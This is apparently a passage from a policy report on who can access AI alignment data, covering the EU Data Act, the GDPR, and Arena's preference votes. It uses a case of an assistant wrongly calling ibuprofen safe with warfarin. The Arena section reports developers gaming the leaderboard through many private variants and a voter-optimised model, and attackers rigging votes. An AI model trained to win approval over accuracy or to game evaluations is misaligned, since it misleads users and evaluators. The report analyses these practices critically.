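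After the Spirit sale, lawmakers in Washington state began promoting a bill that would restrict employers from selling workers' data. Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, reports that the bill would cover even anonymised records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, gave one reason for such a ban in a court brief quoted in its *Companies are selling worker data to train AI*: employers who can sell worker data have an incentive to collect as much as possible and keep it indefinitely. The same could happen if users owned their logs, because companies would have more to buy and users would have an incentive to record more of their lives.

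Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the public a share of AI companies instead of ownership of the data. His office's June 2026 statement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a bill for 50% public ownership of the largest US AI companies. Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. Like Chan and colleagues' royalty, the plan would share the gains without pricing anyone's record, and it wouldn't require a trust to check what developers trained on. But partial public ownership of a company wouldn't entitle the driver to see the warfarin log.

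## How the EU Data Act gives access without ownership

Most of the ownership schemes leave the only copy of the data on the developer's server. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, addresses that problem without deciding who owns the data. It requires companies to hand over data from connected products, such as cars, tractors and fridges.

European Union lawmakers explain in the preamble that they assigned rights of access and use instead of exclusive rights because at least two parties, the manufacturer and the user, create the data from such a product. They also make an argument about risk similar to Zech's, but use it to justify access instead of ownership. Because the user "bears the risks and enjoys the benefits" of the product, they argue, the user should have access to its data. The manufacturer gets no new right to the data.

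### What users can ask for

Under Article 3, manufacturers must design connected products so that users can get the data easily, securely and free of charge. The data must come in a common machine-readable format, with the metadata needed to interpret it. Before a sale or lease, the seller must explain what data the product can generate, how long the company will store it and how to retrieve it. The design duty applies only to products that reach the market after 12 September 2026, so it does not cover most cars on the road.

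Users should have direct access "where relevant and technically feasible", for example by downloading the data from the car's screen. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2024), a guide last updated in January 2026 that the Commission describes as non-authoritative, leaves it to the manufacturer whether to offer direct access. A carmaker may prefer that users request the data through a web portal.

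Article 3 doesn't specify what data a product must record. If a sensor's readings never leave the component that produced them, the manufacturer doesn't have to start storing them for the user. The carmaker and the developer therefore still decide what to collect, and a company could reduce what it has to share by recording less. To limit this, the Commission thinks that if a car processes its readings on board and sends only the results to the manufacturer, the manufacturer should consider ways to give the user the raw readings too.

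Where users cannot access the data directly, Article 4 lets them request it. The data holder must promptly supply, for free, whatever it can obtain without disproportionate effort, at the same quality it has itself. The Commission suggests comparing this with what the company would send to one of its own subsidiaries.

A user is someone who owns, rents or leases the product, or who receives a related service, such as an app that controls it. The Commission gives the example of Sara, who rents a car in Portugal for two weeks. Sara and the rental company are both users, and the manufacturer needs a way to give each of them the right data. An airline passenger isn't a user, because a ticket transfers no rights over the plane. By the same logic, someone who borrows a friend's car probably isn't a user either, even if they asked the assistant about ibuprofen.

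An employer that owns a company car is a user under the Data Act, so it can request the car's data. If the data concern another person, such as the driver, the employer needs a legal basis under the GDPR, and health data must meet stricter conditions. Without a legal basis, the data holder may supply only data it has anonymised. The access right is meant to help drivers, but without these limits an employer could use it to find out who takes warfarin.

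### Manufacturers need permission too

Article 4(13) allows a data holder to use non-personal data only under a contract with the user. A carmaker can therefore no longer use a car's readings just because it holds them. It can't pass them to other companies either, except to fulfil its contract with the user, and it can't use them to weaken the user's commercial position. For example, a tractor maker may not study a farm's data to gain an advantage in negotiations to buy the farmer's crop.

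This rule is the closest the Act comes to property, since the user can forbid a use. But it binds only the data holder and those who get the data through the holder, whereas an exclusive right would bind everyone. The company can also write the permission into the sales contract, for any purpose it states clearly, and the driver will probably tap "accept" as before.

However, the driver can't sign away access, because Article 7 makes terms that reduce the user's rights non-binding, much as the Max Planck Institute had wanted in 2017. The position is less clear for business users, because the preamble allows them to waive their right to use or share data in return for proportionate compensation, but Article 7 makes no exception for businesses.

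### Sending the data to somebody else

Users may not know what to do with a file of sensor readings, so Article 5 lets them tell the data holder to send the data straight to a third party, such as a repair shop, an insurer or a researcher. The recipient may use the data only for purposes agreed with the user, and must delete personal data once it no longer needs them for those purposes. It may not profile people unless the service requires it.

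The user can't choose a gatekeeper to receive the data, because lawmakers thought that gatekeepers already had plenty. Gatekeepers are the very large platform companies that the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act. They include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, all of which develop AI, so the driver couldn't use Article 5 to move an assistant's data to Google. A gatekeeper can still make a voluntary deal with the data holder. The Commission also reads the Act as not requiring transfers to recipients outside the EU, which would let a developer refuse to send data to an American safety lab.

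Neither the user nor the recipient may use the data to develop a connected product that competes with the one it came from. The Act does permit competing services, because lawmakers wanted independent companies to be able to challenge manufacturers on repairs, apps and similar services. A rival carmaker couldn't use the driver's data to design a competing car, but a rival developer could presumably use the part the Act covers to build a competing voice assistant. If a developer's contractual ban on training competing models stopped the driver from sharing data the Act covers, Article 7 would probably make the ban non-binding.

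### What a recipient pays

The user pays nothing, but a business that receives the data may have to pay. Under Articles 8 and 9, the data holder must offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and explain how it calculated its price. For example, if a carmaker invests €200,000 in collecting data from a fleet of cars and then spends €4,000 formatting and sending it, it may ask a large insurer for the €4,000 plus a margin that reflects the investment. A small company or a non-profit research group pays no more than the €4,000, unless it is tied to a larger firm.

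The preamble describes the charge as compensation for making the data available, not a price for the data itself, and says it could be lower because the user's product helped to generate the data. But the Commission confirms that there is no fixed upper limit for large recipients.

The arrangement resembles a liability rule, except that the data holder must also deliver the data. This gives access to data that would otherwise stay locked on the holder's server, provided that a user requests it.

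Users can take a refusal to a certified dispute body, which should decide within 90 days. If the data holder loses, it pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses in good faith doesn't have to cover the data holder's costs. The decision is binding only if both sides agreed to that beforehand, so a company can still insist on going to court.

### When the data contain trade secrets

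A data holder can't refuse a request just by calling the data a trade secret. The Commission points out that the holder decides for itself what to label as secret, so the label alone could otherwise defeat any request. Articles 4 and 5 set out a procedure instead:

1. The data holder identifies which data are trade secrets.
2. It agrees on proportionate safeguards with the user or the third party, such as a confidentiality agreement or strict rules on who can open the file.
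3. If they can't agree, or the recipient breaks the safeguards, the data holder may withhold the secret data or suspend sharing.
4. In exceptional circumstances it may refuse outright, if it can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite the safeguards.

The preamble defines serious damage as serious and irreparable loss. The data holder needs objective evidence, for example that trade secret law is hard to enforce in another country, and must make the case separately for each request. Whenever it withholds, suspends or refuses data sharing, it must give written reasons and notify a national authority. The user or third party can complain to that authority or go to court.

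Suppose the driver asks the developer to send a year of heating and navigation commands to a rival assistant. The developer objects that some fields in the log reveal how its software breaks a request into steps. It would have to mark those fields and propose safeguards, perhaps letting the rival's engineers read them on a secure server. It could withhold them only by proving irreparable loss, and it would still have to send everything else.

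The weak point is that a company can withhold data when the parties disagree about safeguards, and it can cause that disagreement by insisting on burdensome ones. It does not have to prove that disclosure would damage it. The safeguards must be proportionate, and the authority can order the company to start sharing, but for a small company waiting to launch a product, a few months of delay may do as much harm as a refusal.

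Under a separate safety exception, users and data holders can agree to restrict access if sharing could undermine a product's legally required security and seriously endanger people. This could apply if, for example, someone could learn from a car's data how to unlock its brakes remotely.

### Rules that reach beyond connected products

Article 13 applies to the data clauses in contracts between businesses, whether or not a connected product is involved. If one business imposes such a clause on another, the clause isn't binding if it grossly deviates from good commercial practice, contrary to good faith and fair dealing. The Act presumes that a clause is unfair if, for instance, it prevents the other business from getting a copy of data it provided or generated.

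Article 13 might help the carmaker get the warfarin log. If the developer's standard contract denied the carmaker a copy of its own drivers' conversations, it could challenge the clause by arguing that its service had generated them. But a clause counts as imposed only if the other side tried to negotiate it and failed. In McCabe's experience, even large customers almost never negotiate over who keeps what a model learns, so many of them would fail this test. A copy of the log also wouldn't include the improvement to the model. Article 13 doesn't help the driver, because consumers have to rely on older consumer law.

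Articles 14 to 22 let public bodies demand data from private companies in cases of exceptional need. In a public emergency, such as a pandemic or a major cyberattack, a body can demand data it couldn't otherwise get in time. It may ask for personal data, with names replaced by codes, if non-personal data isn't enough. Outside an emergency, it can demand only non-personal data, for a specific task the law has given it, and only after exhausting other means, such as offering to buy the data at market rates. In either case, it may share the data with non-profit researchers for work compatible with the purpose of the request.

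All but very small firms must supply data for an emergency response free of charge. In most other cases they can ask for payment. Article 20 of the Act allows this payment to cover costs plus a reasonable margin, although the European Commission's *Data Act explained* mentions only costs.

A medicines regulator that heard about the warfarin answer could hardly call it a public emergency. It might demand anonymous figures on how often the assistant gives dangerous advice about drugs, but only if a law assigned it this task and it had tried other sources first. These powers suit a flood or an epidemic better than a fault that appears in one conversation at a time.

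### How much of an AI assistant's data the Act covers

The access rules in Articles 3 to 5 cover virtual assistants only insofar as they interact with a connected product or a related service. The Commission treats a service as related if it exchanges data with the product in both directions and affects how the product works. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a language model serving as a car's conversational interface brings its provider within these rules. In Gauci's view, whether the rules apply depends on what the software does and how the company sells it, regardless of whether it is called AI.

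Two exclusions matter for alignment data. The first covers inferred or derived data, which a company produces through further investment, particularly with complex proprietary algorithms. The cabin temperature is raw data, while a developer's estimate of the driver's mood is derived. The second covers content, such as a film watched on a connected television. The Commission takes content to mean something like creative work for people to enjoy. A question about ibuprofen doesn't seem to fit that description, although a developer might argue that the assistant's written answer does.

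| Data in the warfarin case | Can the driver demand it under Articles 3 to 5? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time, location and sensor readings | Yes, if the data holder can readily obtain them | The car generated them in use |
| A command to turn up the heating | Yes | The assistant was operating the car |
| Raw audio of the ibuprofen question | Disputed | The car's microphone recorded it, but the subject had nothing to do with the car |
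| Text of the question and answer | Probably not | Unrelated to the use of the car |
| Thumbs-down on the car's screen | Disputed | A recorded user action, but about an unrelated answer |
| Contractor's choice and the reward model's scores | No | The developer produced them later |
| Testers' fifty rephrasings | No | They came from a test, not from the driver's use |
| Near-miss report | No, apart from any sensor readings attached to it | The carmaker's staff wrote it |

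The preamble supports both sides on the raw audio. It lists audio among the physical quantities that sensors measure, which favours the driver. It also excludes data that a virtual assistant produces if they are "unrelated to the use of a connected product", which favours the developer. A court might decide that the Act covers the microphone's recording but not the transcript, even though both contain the same words.

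The carmaker may have another way to get the full log. Gauci argues that businesses that pay for metered access to a model are in substance buying computing power, so the Act's rules on switching between cloud services apply. A customer that switches can take its "exportable data", which includes the inputs and outputs that its use of the service generated, but not the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property. From 12 January 2027 the provider may not charge for the switch. The carmaker could get the ibuprofen question from the developer's server this way, but the driver would not receive it.

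According to Gauci, consumer chatbots probably fall outside the switching rules because their users want answers rather than computing power. If the driver had used an ordinary chatbot at home, the Data Act would therefore offer little help, and the driver would have to rely on the GDPR. Gauci also finds no way to use the Act to obtain a model's training data or weights.

### The first year, and the attempt to change the rules

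It is hard to tell how well access has worked since September 2025. The most useful evidence would be how many users asked for data, how often companies refused, and how long people waited. The Act should eventually produce some of this evidence, because companies must notify authorities when they withhold data, and dispute bodies must publish annual reports on outcomes and delays. The Commission has revised its guide four times since September 2024, which suggests companies still have questions about what the rules mean but doesn't show whether users are getting their data.

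On 19 November 2025, little more than two months after the Act began to apply, the Commission proposed changes to it in the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would add a new ground for refusing to disclose trade secrets, which a data holder could use if it showed a high risk that the secrets would reach companies from countries with weaker protection than the EU's, or EU companies under their control. It would also limit public bodies' demands for data to public emergencies, including preventing further damage and recovering afterwards. A medicines regulator would then lose the already narrow non-emergency route.

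EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, opposed the package. It objected that the Commission hadn't identified what prevents data sharing in practice, and warned that the changes would concentrate control in the companies that hold data. The complaint is reasonable, especially about the trade-secret change. The Commission could have supported its case with examples if companies were losing valuable secrets under the existing procedure. If companies were instead abusing that procedure to avoid sharing, a new ground for refusal would make the problem worse.

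National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, disagreed about how strongly to protect trade secrets. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that Germany, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France, among others, wanted stronger protection. Czechia took the opposite view, warning in comments the Council circulated after a June 2026 meeting that the draft would make the exemptions "widely applicable" and undermine the Act's main principles. Agence Europe did not list access for public bodies among the main unresolved issues.

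Some business groups want to exclude trade secrets from the Act altogether. Since data holders decide what to label as secret, this exclusion would almost let them choose what to share.

The governments had expected to agree in late June. According to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), they took the item off the agenda after Germany, Czechia and six other countries asked for more time. They agreed on their negotiating position, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), its aims include protecting trade secrets and making it easier to train AI on personal data, which the GDPR governs. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

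Austria had explained its objections two weeks earlier in *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (APA-OTS, 2026). It complained that the compromise lacked clear rules for access requests involving trade secrets, and that future Commission guidelines wouldn't provide enough certainty. Companies on either side of a request might well agree. A vague exception for trade secrets favours the side that can wait longer, which is usually the company holding the data.

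The European Parliament is moving in a somewhat different direction. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft from the civil liberties and industry committees that would add oversight provisions to the Data Act. The draft was a compromise between the two committees, but in October *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the Parliament's camps were still far apart.

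Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, after which it will negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Any part of the proposal could still change, and the 2023 rules remain in force until the negotiations finish. Gauci expects the Omnibus to tighten the limits on access if it passes.

### What alignment data could borrow

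Several parts of the Act would work for alignment data with little change. A law could give chatbot users a right to their logs that no contract can remove, and let them send the logs to a third party that may use them only for an agreed purpose. The pricing rule would also work well, since a university could pay the cost of preparing a file without paying for the developer's whole investment. The trade-secret procedure would work too, preferably with a deadline for agreeing on safeguards. Public bodies' power to demand data already covers AI developers, but legislators would need to lower the threshold from a public emergency to something like a pattern of serious failures.

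Other parts of the Act depend on a physical product. The Act identifies users by what they own or rent, while a chatbot user has only an account. It protects manufacturers by banning the use of their data to develop competing products, but it permits that use for competing services, and an AI assistant is a service. If legislators copied that distinction, rivals could train on any log that a user sent them. If legislators instead banned the use of logs to develop competing assistants, they would write developers' current contract terms into law.

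The Data Act's line between raw and derived data would be harder to adapt to preference data. An independent mechanic fixing a tractor needs the raw readings, and the manufacturer's analysis is an extra. In preference data, the valuable part is the judgement that somebody added afterwards, so a rule that covered the driver's question but not the contractor's comparison would miss most of what makes the record useful for training.

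The Act also relies on individual users to make requests, which works when each user's data is useful by itself. A mechanic can repair a tractor using only that tractor's readings, but a safety researcher needs conversations from many people. Suppose that drivers have ten million conversations with the assistant and that one in 200,000 contains a dangerous answer, so 50 do. If 1% of the conversations reach a safety lab, regardless of their content, the lab has only about a 40% chance of seeing any of the dangerous answers. Drivers who received a bad answer might be more willing to share, which would improve the odds, but many of them won't know that the answer was bad.

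The Act's preamble suggests that intermediaries could gather data from many users for machine learning, as long as each user keeps control. That would help if enough people joined, but a researcher who wants to know how often the assistant fails would still do better with a random sample from the developer's logs. The Data Act gives researchers no right to request one.

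## Pooled preference data and unequal access to it

Companies that commission preference data rarely disclose who else can use it. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a public website that ranks AI models, is a partial exception. Members of the public compare answers there for free, competing developers receive some of the resulting data, and outside researchers have estimated how much each developer gets.

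### How Arena collects and shares its data

If the driver had asked Arena whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, it would have sent the question to two models of its choosing and shown both answers without the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors then vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only afterwards learn which models wrote the answers. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models, to turn the votes into a single score for each model. That score determines the model's place on a public leaderboard.

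Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started Arena in 2023, and it became a company in April 2025. That September it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026 the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

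Voters get free use of the models. Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, they own their prompts and the answers but give Arena a permanent, irrevocable licence to share both and earn money from them. Arena's *Privacy Policy* allows it to publish this material and to give it to AI developers, who may use it to improve their products. The terms also forbid voters from submitting personal medical information, so the driver would have broken them by mentioning the prescription.

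A developer that runs its model on its own servers gets every prompt Arena sends to that model and can store them. Arena also gives developers some of the votes and conversations. A developer whose model runs on somebody else's servers usually relies on what Arena publishes or hands over, and in 2025 could request only 20% of the data involving its own models.

### Who gets the data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It estimated each developer's share of the data from how often that developer's models took part. Proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, shared 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Google alone received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%.

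These three groups' shares add up to 100%, even though each prompt goes to two models. The percentages therefore seem to count model appearances rather than separate prompts. If so, a company whose models made a fifth of the appearances could have seen up to two fifths of all the prompts.

Replying to the paper, Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and objected to a much lower figure that left out open-weight models. The paper's own estimates for both kinds of open model add up to 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree about the total. Arena defends the distribution by saying that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and that the biggest companies often have several of these models. That is sensible for a website that needs visitors, but it gives the most new data to developers that are already ahead.

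Developers can also increase their share by testing several unreleased versions of a model at once. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. In their own test, going from one version to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena's choices also had a large effect. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the startup Reka. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

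Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, and they acknowledge this in the paper. They had to identify unreleased models by prompting each one to name its developer, which isn't fully reliable. Their scan for these models covered only January to March 2025, when Meta was preparing a launch, so it probably makes Meta look unusual. The overall shares are more reliable because they cover a much longer period and roughly match Arena's own figure for open models.

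Arena denied favouring large companies and said any developer could test as many versions as its systems could handle. It pointed out that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. That policy, from the research group that then ran the site (LMSYS, 2024), explained how to test an unreleased model but didn't mention testing several at once. Singh and colleagues found no university labs running private tests. If only some developers know they can test several versions, access is still unequal, even if nobody intended it.

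### Does the data make models better?

To measure how training on Arena data affects performance, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, keeping the amount of training constant. They drew 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena and the rest from Cohere's own collection. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. An OpenAI model judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

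| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the benefit was specific to the kind of question asked on Arena. They consider their estimate conservative, because some companies probably have five to ten times as much Arena data as the researchers used.

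Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts, relies on an AI judge and contains no human votes, so the result is weak evidence about the real leaderboard. The number of prompts matters little, because with 500 prompts chance typically moves a win rate by about two percentage points, and this one rose by 26. The AI judge is a more serious weakness. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's for models in general, but a model trained on Arena data might learn a style that the judge rates more highly than people do.

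The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The results therefore suggest that Arena's prompts and answers are valuable, but they don't show how much the votes would add if a developer used them to train a reward model.

There is even less evidence about alignment, because neither test checked whether the model had become more honest or less likely to give dangerous advice. Giving people answers they like is part of alignment, so a higher win rate is some evidence of better alignment. But voters can only reward qualities they notice. A driver who had never heard of the bleeding risk might well vote for the short, confident answer that ibuprofen is fine. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites research finding that preference-based rankings favour answers that seem helpful and only weakly encourage accuracy, honesty and safety.

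Meta's Llama 4 launch illustrates the difference between pleasing voters and improving the product. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena complained that Meta hadn't made clear that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly downloadable version. In July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena began ranking models on factual accuracy as well as preference.

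### Caps, full release or Arena's own rules

Singh and colleagues want a published limit on private testing, for example three unreleased versions per developer at a time, and they want Arena to publish every score. They also want Arena to choose models for comparison according to how uncertain their scores are, and to retire the same proportion of proprietary and open models.

Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, argues that caps wouldn't make the competition fair, because large companies would keep the data they had already collected and could buy more elsewhere. Dominguez-Olmedo proposes that Arena release all its data to everyone. Any extra preference data a rich company bought would add less, and other researchers would gain a large collection of real human judgements, which are scarce.

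Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows every developer to test several versions of a model "subject to our system's constraints". In it, Arena promises that at least 20% of comparisons will be between publicly available models and that it will list the models it retires. Arena publishes unspecified "portions" of its data and gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models.

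LMSYS promised the public more access in its 2024 policy. It committed to publishing 20% of the votes with their prompts and answers, and to giving developers early access only to data that it would later publish. The 2026 policy includes neither commitment.

Full release would threaten Arena's income the most. When LMArena announced its paid service, it offered customers detailed analysis, representative samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. If it published everything immediately, developers could do much of the analysis themselves, although they would still need Arena to test an unreleased model with the public. The argument that collectors need an incentive is stronger here than for most machine data, because Arena's revenue depends on the feedback it collects. Even so, controlling the data doesn't guarantee success. Yupp, Arena's only direct competitor, closed in March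 2026 after raising $33 million.

Arena gathered its first 800,000 votes without selling anything, relying on donated money and computing credits, so a smaller public project might survive on grants. Arena's current policy protects its income best. A cap on private tests would cost it less than full release, though the cap would limit what the largest customers could buy.

If Arena delayed the full release of its data, it could still sell early access. Fresh data has extra commercial value because users often repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, the following month. Researchers studying how people judge medical answers could wait six months for the data, but a developer about to launch a model could not.

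Full release is also the worst option for privacy. Arena's *FAQ* gives privacy as one reason for not releasing full conversation logs and promises to remove identifying details from any data it publishes or shares with developers. But automated filters make mistakes. If a filter hypothetically missed such details in one prompt in ten thousand, publishing ten million prompts would expose about a thousand people, and Arena couldn't recall the copies. It could publish only the votes, but nobody can train a reward model on them without the text of the answers. Caps would reduce how many prompts each company stores but wouldn't make any individual prompt safer.

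None of the three approaches prevents gaming, because anyone who knows what Arena's users tend to ask can train a model for those questions. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts this and thinks that letting everybody train this way would make people consider how much the ranking should count. That is a good answer to the complaint about unfair competition, but it is less reassuring for alignment, because every developer would have the same reason to train for voters' approval, even when voters can't recognise a dangerous answer.

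Private tests also let a developer release whichever version scores best. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, this could raise a score by as much as 100 points. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, which would disappear as new votes came in. Arena now marks such scores as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after the model's release. This addresses lucky scores, but the developer still keeps all the prompts from its private tests.

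Dishonest voting is a separate problem. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes research in which a few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings. It also cites research in which attackers could tell which model had written an anonymous answer and vote accordingly. Releasing all the data would give attackers more labelled examples to learn from. Arena could counter this with stricter checks on voters, whether or not it released all the data.

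The best compromise for alignment research seems to be to release filtered conversations and votes after a delay and allow supervised access to the more sensitive prompts. Arena could also publish each developer's share of the data every quarter, as Singh and colleagues suggest for its sampling records. This wouldn't reveal anyone's conversations, and outsiders wouldn't have to take months to reconstruct the figures.

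### What anyone can download

Arena has released collections of 33,000, 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons with their text. Together they make up less than 3% of the more than 10 million comparisons people had submitted by June 2026. Arena has also published about 1.9 million results without the prompts. Other groups have released smaller collections, some better documented.

| Data set | Year | Size | Licence |
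|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Conversations | 2023 | About 161,000 messages and 461,000 quality ratings | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |
| PRISM | 2024 | About 8,000 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries | Commercial use allowed for people's text but not for models' answers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | More than 40,000 comparisons | CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use with credit |
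| Arena's 140,000 comparisons | 2025 | About 140,000 comparisons | CC BY 4.0 |

OpenAssistant is now mainly of historical interest. Its more than 13,000 volunteers showed that an open project could attract a lot of unpaid work. But volunteers wrote the assistant's replies as well as the questions, so their ratings don't measure how people judge current models' answers.

Even small public releases help outsiders check developers' methods. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) used public votes and ratings to examine how leaderboards and reward models turn comparisons into scores. It found that predictions can be wrong when two versions of related models compete, and its corrections could make evaluations more accurate. A developer could have found this privately but would have had little reason to tell its competitors.

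Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Nvidia's HelpSteer is the largest recent series of human preference data released for models. Collecting such data is expensive. Lambert puts the price of a fairly small contract with a labelling company at about $500,000, for which the company might deliver weekly batches of comparisons for six weeks.

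Paying for preference data doesn't necessarily give the buyer a right to publish it. According to Lambert, labelling companies' standard contracts often forbid open release. In Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, Lambert recalls buying preference data to share while at the AI company Hugging Face, but contract terms and legal negotiations delayed some releases and stopped others. A public funder that wants open data should therefore settle publication rights before labelling starts.

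An open licence doesn't remove every legal doubt either, because it can't cancel developers' bans on using their models' answers to train competing models, though those bans may be weak.

### How far AI feedback can replace people

Developers can also have a language model choose the better answer. They give it the question, the two answers and written instructions, and it produces a preference label in seconds. Lambert reports that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models because human data is so hard to collect. The mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public.

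Access to other people's preference data matters least for tasks where developers need hardly any human judgement. In mathematics, a program can check the answers and label the correct one as better. For an instruction such as "start each sentence with the letter g", a developer can have a model write one poem with the instruction and another without it, then label the first as better. Lambert notes that training on such pairs has improved models' mathematics and their ability to follow instructions.

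In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models built on millions of its users' preferences. People no longer have to vote on each new answer, but the rankings still depend on votes that Arena holds. A competitor without a similar collection couldn't easily build the same thing, so automation may make a large store of old votes more valuable.

Pooled preference data also needs updating. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses repeated votes on unchanged models to study whether people's standards have risen. If they have, a judge model trained on last year's votes would rate responses too highly by current standards. Old comparisons also become less useful for training as models change.

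AI feedback could still greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a developer has an AI judge label a million pairs of medical answers, and pharmacists check 400 of them chosen at random. If the pharmacists agree with the judge on 90%, the true rate is probably between 87% and 93%. But if only one pair in a thousand concerns warfarin, the sample will probably contain none, and a judge that always gets warfarin wrong could pass the check. The developer would have to select such cases deliberately, using reports from people like the driver to decide which topics to check.

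A model can't replace people when a label's authority comes from their consent. If a developer asks a representative group how an assistant should handle a political controversy, as in Coyne's authority model, accurately predicting the group's answer is not the same as asking them.

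## Conversation logs, privacy and access for users and researchers

Conversation logs are harder to share than votes on answers because they contain so much about people's lives. In the EU, the GDPR governs any use of information about an identifiable person. This limits what a legislator could achieve by making somebody the owner of a log or by giving outsiders access to it.

### Why nobody can simply sell a chat

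Suppose the driver sold the warfarin log to a developer. Under the GDPR, the driver could withdraw consent the next day, and no contract can remove the right to see the data or have errors corrected. The buyer would never get the secure title that makes property valuable. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, wrote in 2019 guidelines that personal data is not a tradeable commodity because data protection is a fundamental right. A company may still pay people for permission to use their data, but they can withdraw that permission.

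A chat may also describe people other than the user. If the driver asks about a husband's warfarin, the husband has rights over the log even though he never used the assistant and may not know the log exists. A company usually needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use health data, and the driver can't consent for him.

This restricts access as well as ownership. Under the GDPR, one person's copy must not harm the rights of others. This rule rarely matters when the driver asks for the log, because the driver already knows what it contains about the husband. But a hospital that wants ten thousand such logs needs a legal ground that covers everyone mentioned in them.

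### What users can ask for

The GDPR entitles the driver to a copy of the ibuprofen question because its right of access depends only on whether the data concerns the driver. The Data Act probably doesn't, since the question had nothing to do with the car. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask a company what data it holds about them, why it holds the data, how long it will keep it and who has received it, and can demand a copy. The company normally has a month to reply, and the first copy is free. The driver would probably write to the carmaker, and the developer would have to help if it handles the log on the carmaker's behalf.

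People don't have to give a reason for requesting a copy of their data. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a patient could demand a free copy of dental records to prepare a claim against the dentist. A driver could therefore request the log to support a complaint or to give it to a researcher.

Article 20, on portability, lets people obtain their data in a machine-readable format and have it sent to another company where this is technically feasible. It is narrower than Article 15. It applies only if the company uses the data on the basis of consent or a contract with the person, not "legitimate interest", which permits use without consent when the company's reasons outweigh the harm to the person. It also covers only data that the person provided, which EU regulators take to include data that a company observes, such as a location history, but not data that it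 infers.

| Part of the warfarin records | Article 15 (access) | Article 20 (portability) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and thumbs-down | Yes | Yes |
| Time and location | Yes | Yes, as observed data |
| Assistant's answer | Yes, as far as it concerns the driver | Unclear, since the system wrote it |
| A stored guess that the driver has a heart condition | Yes | No, because it is inferred |
| Contractor's choice between two answers | Probably not | No |
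| Near-miss report | The parts about the driver | At most, the driver's own complaint |

Whether the contractor's choice is the driver's personal data is debatable. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, partly because they assess the candidate. The contractor was assessing the assistant, so the choice is probably not about the driver, even though the driver's question led to it.

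Removing names can also weaken the right of access. If a company can no longer tell whose chat it holds, Article 11 of the GDPR excuses it from most requests unless the person supplies enough information to find the chat. According to its Gemini privacy notice, Google detaches chats from users' accounts before human reviewers see them. This protects users' privacy, but it may also prevent them from getting copies of the chats that reviewers have read.

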